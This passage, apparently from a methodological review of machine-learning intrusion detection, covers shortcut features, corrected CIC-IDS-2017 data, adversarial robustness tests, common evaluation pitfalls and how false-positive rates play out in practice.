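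In UNSW-NB15, the protocol and the time-to-live (TTL) values separate benign from malicious traffic with 98% accuracy. TTL limits how many routers can forward a packet, and its starting value depends on the sender's operating system. The benign and malicious traffic happened to involve different mixes of operating systems.

Flood and colleagues used this to test AJSMA, the version of JSMA that follows protocol rules. They compared it with a simple attack that changed only the protocol, the round-trip time and the TTL values to look benign, without any access to the model. The simple attack succeeded every time on every model they tried. AJSMA also succeeded every time on the neural network used to compute it, but only 79% of the time on other neural networks and 17% on decision trees. The simple attack isn't realistic, since many attacks can't switch protocols, but AJSMA's rules also allow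 the switch. UNSW-NB15 therefore can't show which of the two attacks is better in general.

### How a shortcut changes a robustness test

A shortcut feature separates the classes in a dataset for reasons unrelated to the intrusions themselves. A detector that relies on such a feature looks fragile if an adversarial attack changes the feature and robust if it doesn't.

Suppose a feature s is 1 in every malicious flow in a benchmark and 0 in every benign flow, only because the attacks came from a different operating system. Let r be the packet rate, scaled from 0 to 1. One detector flags a flow if 3s + r is above 1.5, and another flags it if r is above 0.55.

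| Malicious flow | s | r | Detector with shortcut | Detector without shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1 | 0.8 | flagged | flagged |
| Slowed down | 1 | 0.5 | flagged | accepted |
| Sent from another system | 0 | 0.8 | accepted | flagged |

The detector with the shortcut misses an ordinary attack from a different machine, even when the attacker makes no attempt to evade detection. But if the tester alters only timing, that detector appears perfectly robust and the other appears useless.

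Whether a test should let the attack change a shortcut feature depends on what a real attacker controls. Raj and colleagues' random forest may have looked unusually fragile because their attack could change the time of capture, which an intruder can't edit. Senders do set the TTL, so a test that holds it fixed can make a detector look more robust than it is.

In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) attacked four detectors on a corrected version of CIC-IDS-2017. The attacks could change 42 features, including packet sizes and timing, but not protocol fields, TCP flags or initial window sizes. The two tree ensembles still detected 99.7% of altered flows under the strongest attack at a budget of 0.2. An exact search supported these scores, so a poor search is unlikely to explain them.

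The choice of features is a more likely weakness. The initial window size is how much data a computer announces it can receive at the start of a connection. Flood and colleagues found that this feature alone identifies the Hulk flood almost perfectly in the 2018 data but identifies no Hulk flows in the 2017 data. Engelen and colleagues' random forest also used it to distinguish fragments of different attacks. Attackers can change the window size on their own machines, so a further test should either allow that change or retrain the detectors without the feature.

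Removing a suspected shortcut can change results greatly. CADE flags traffic unlike anything in its training data. Its evaluation on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 kept each flow's timestamp, which is nearly enough to identify the attacks because they took place in short periods. When Flood and colleagues removed the timestamp, CADE's F1 on unseen infiltration traffic fell from 0.9999 to 0.0537. On the corrected data without timestamps, F1 was 0.9964 for infiltration but zero for SSH password guessing, so the effects of correcting the data and removing the shortcut varied widely by class.

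### Corrected versions and who uses them

Engelen and colleagues released a corrected CIC-IDS-2017, and Liu and colleagues later published corrected versions of both datasets. Rosay, Cheval and colleagues, in *Network Intrusion Detection*, built a separate program to extract and label the 2017 flows. Results on these versions aren't directly comparable, because what counts as a flow or an attack differs between them.

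Correcting a dataset can't fix mistakes in the original experiment. For example, the Hulk tool told the server to close each connection instead of keeping it open, which made the attack ineffective. The NetFlow datasets convert the same packets to another format, which also leaves the attacks unchanged.

Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers published between 2015 and 2023 and found two that used corrected data, although many of the 38 appeared before any corrected version was available. Use of corrected data is still mixed. Zaro used a corrected version with about 2.1 million flows. Zhao and Hassan also used corrected data, as did *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026). But *Hybrid Topological Data Analysis and LSTM Networks for Enhanced Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) and *A Hybrid CNN-LSTM Intrusion Detection Framework for Cybersecurity* (2026) both describe a dataset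 of about 2.8 million flows, which is the size of the original release.

Even the corrected data contain many duplicate flows. Zaro removed exact duplicates and flows whose features appeared under more than one label, 384,774 flows (18%) in all. Only 7,695 port-scan flows remained, compared with about 159,000 in Engelen and colleagues' version. If a tester splits such data at random without removing duplicates, copies of the same flow can end up in both the training and test sets. An adversarially trained detector may then be tested on altered flows nearly identical to those it saw in training.

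Creating extra examples doesn't add the missing variety. SMOTE, a common method for balancing classes, generates new records with values between those of similar existing ones. In the corrected Heartbleed class, every flow has the same total for one packet-length feature, and Flood and colleagues found that this was still true after SMOTE.

### Ten common pitfalls

These problems aren't confined to intrusion detection. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, describe ten pitfalls that can make a security system look better than it is:

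| Pitfall | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data don't represent real conditions |
| Label inaccuracy | The labels are wrong or unstable |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that would be unavailable in practice |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns shortcuts |
| Biased parameter selection | The tester tunes settings on the test data |
| Inappropriate baseline | The comparison omits simpler or competing methods |
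| Inappropriate performance measures | The scores ignore practical needs, such as few false alarms |
| Base-rate fallacy | The interpretation ignores how rare attacks are |
| Lab-only evaluation | The test ignores practical limitations |
| Inappropriate threat model | The test ignores attacks on the model itself |

"Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security" reviewed thirty papers published over ten years at the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers assessed each paper and gave it the benefit of the doubt. Every paper had at least three pitfalls. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of them, data snooping in 73%, and lab-only evaluations, unsuitable performance measures and inadequate threat models each in more than half. The thirty papers were chosen as prominent examples, so the percentages don't estimate how common the pitfalls are across all security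 research.

Arp and colleagues' intrusion-detection case study shows the value of a simple baseline. Kitsune computes 115 features for each packet and passes them to twelve autoencoders, whose outputs go to a final autoencoder. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that only counts packets in a ten-second window. The rule finds the lower and upper quartiles of the counts in clean traffic, Q₁ and Q₃, and raises an alert if the count falls outside

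Q₁ − 1.5·(Q₃ − Q₁) to Q₃ + 1.5·(Q₃ − Q₁)

On a recording of the Mirai botnet, the rule detected 99.6% of malicious packets at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while Kitsune detected 88.2%. The task was easy because the number of packets in the recording changes sharply when the attack begins, and benign activity seems to stop. Arp and colleagues don't claim that the rule would catch Mirai on a real network. But results on this dataset can't justify Kitsune's thirteen autoencoders, and a layered defence should also be compared with whichever of its layers needs the least computation.

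They also warn against removing flows with uncertain labels from the test data, because an operator can't remove them from real traffic. This raises a question about Zaro's data cleaning, which removed identical records with different labels. Zaro is right that no detector could classify such records correctly under both labels, but they still cause missed attacks or false alarms, and leaving them out makes both rates look lower.

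### What a false-positive rate means in practice

Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 flows, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are malicious. A detector with 99% recall catches 990 of them. If it flags 5% of the 999,000 benign flows, it also raises 49,950 false alarms, so only 1.9% of its alerts are real.

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 990 | 99,900 | 1.0% |
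| 5% | 990 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9.0% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 49.8% |

If π is the share of flows that are malicious, the share of alerts that are real (the precision) is

recall · π / [recall · π + FPR · (1 − π)]

Benchmarks hide this problem because attacks make up a far larger share of their traffic than of traffic on most networks. In the original CIC-IDS-2017, about 20% of flows are malicious. On that mixture, the detector with 99% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would have a precision of 83%.

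A defence can therefore improve robustness but raise too many false alarms to be usable. Suppose an extra layer cuts the ASR from 20% to 2% but raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 5%. With 1,000 attacks, all altered, and 999,000 benign samples, the layer catches 180 more attacks and adds 39,960 false alarms, or 222 for every extra attack caught. Loosening the original detector's threshold until it also flagged 5% of benign traffic might have caught just as many attacks. This trade-off matters most for systems that raise an alert whenever any layer does, since each layer adds false alarms.

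Robustness results should compare systems at the same low false-positive rate. The tester should set the thresholds on benign traffic that is in neither the training set nor the test set, then check the rate on the test set. At a rate of 0.1%, 40,000 benign flows produce about 40 false alarms, which is enough for a rough estimate. A few hundred flows are far too few because they would usually produce none.

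The tester should also report recall separately for each type of attack. Botnet flows make up only 0.07% of the original CIC-IDS-2017, so even if an attack hid all of them, overall accuracy would fall by no more than 0.07 percentage points. Separate figures would also show when a detector gives every flow the same label, as the SVM in the SHIELD-IDS tests apparently did. Recall for small classes needs a margin of error. Zaro's test sets, for example, contain only 32 web attacks each, so one flow changes recall by three percentage points.

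Clean performance has to be measured on the complete system, with every layer switched on and the same settings as in the attack test. If a paper reports the false-positive rate of the classifier alone but the attack success rate (ASR) of the classifier and screen together, the two figures describe different systems, and no operator could get both at once.

### New traffic and new networks

Traffic changes over time, so a threshold that is right today may soon produce too many alarms. Zaro set each threshold to flag 1% of benign validation traffic, then compared a random split of the data with one that trained on the earliest 70% of each class and tested on the rest. The table gives detection rates under the attacks used in this comparison and for attack families left out of training:

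| Model | Altered attacks, random split | Altered attacks, later traffic | New families, random split | New families, later traffic | FPR, later traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8% | 98.5% | 76.2% | 69.6% | 1.6% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 99.8% | 98.2% | 40.2% | 37.2% | 1.4% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 80.3% | 25.8% | 18.2% | 1.6% |

An increase in the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.6% would add about 6,000 false alarms in the example of a million flows. The real change over months could be much larger. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* points out that each attack in CIC-IDS-2017 lasts between 20 minutes and 7 hours, so splitting the dataset by time tests a detector against very little change.

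The table also shows that a detector's resistance to altered attacks is weak evidence that it will catch new ones. XGBoost catches almost every altered flow from attack families it knows but fewer than half of the flows from a family it has never seen. A high robustness score may only mean that the altered flows stay close to familiar attacks.

Testing a detector on data from a second network is even harder. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest was 95.08% accurate on UNSW-NB15 and 99.79% on TON_IoT when it was trained and tested on the same dataset, but its performance dropped sharply when it was tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) trained models on each of four datasets and tested them on the other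 three. Performance fell by an average of 56.28% for supervised models and 28.33% for unsupervised ones. The unsupervised models may have started from a lower score, so their smaller drop doesn't necessarily make them better.

*Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) reports that Cantone and colleagues also found a drop in accuracy, which they attributed to peculiarities of the datasets. Their four classifiers went from near-perfect accuracy on one dataset to chance level on others.

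Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022), in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested detectors on attacks from other networks. Performance generally fell, but a detector trained on one set of denial-of-service attacks worked very well on others carried out by different means. The benign traffic in that test came from the detector's own network, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms it would raise elsewhere.

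False alarms are a particular concern for layered defences, because an autoencoder or distance check that learns what is normal on one network may flag ordinary traffic on another. The operator can reset the thresholds using local benign traffic, but each layer may then miss more attacks. When testing on a second network, testers should therefore reset the thresholds and measure recall on unaltered attacks before running the adversarial attack. The attack success rate should include attacks that the detector misses even when they are unaltered.
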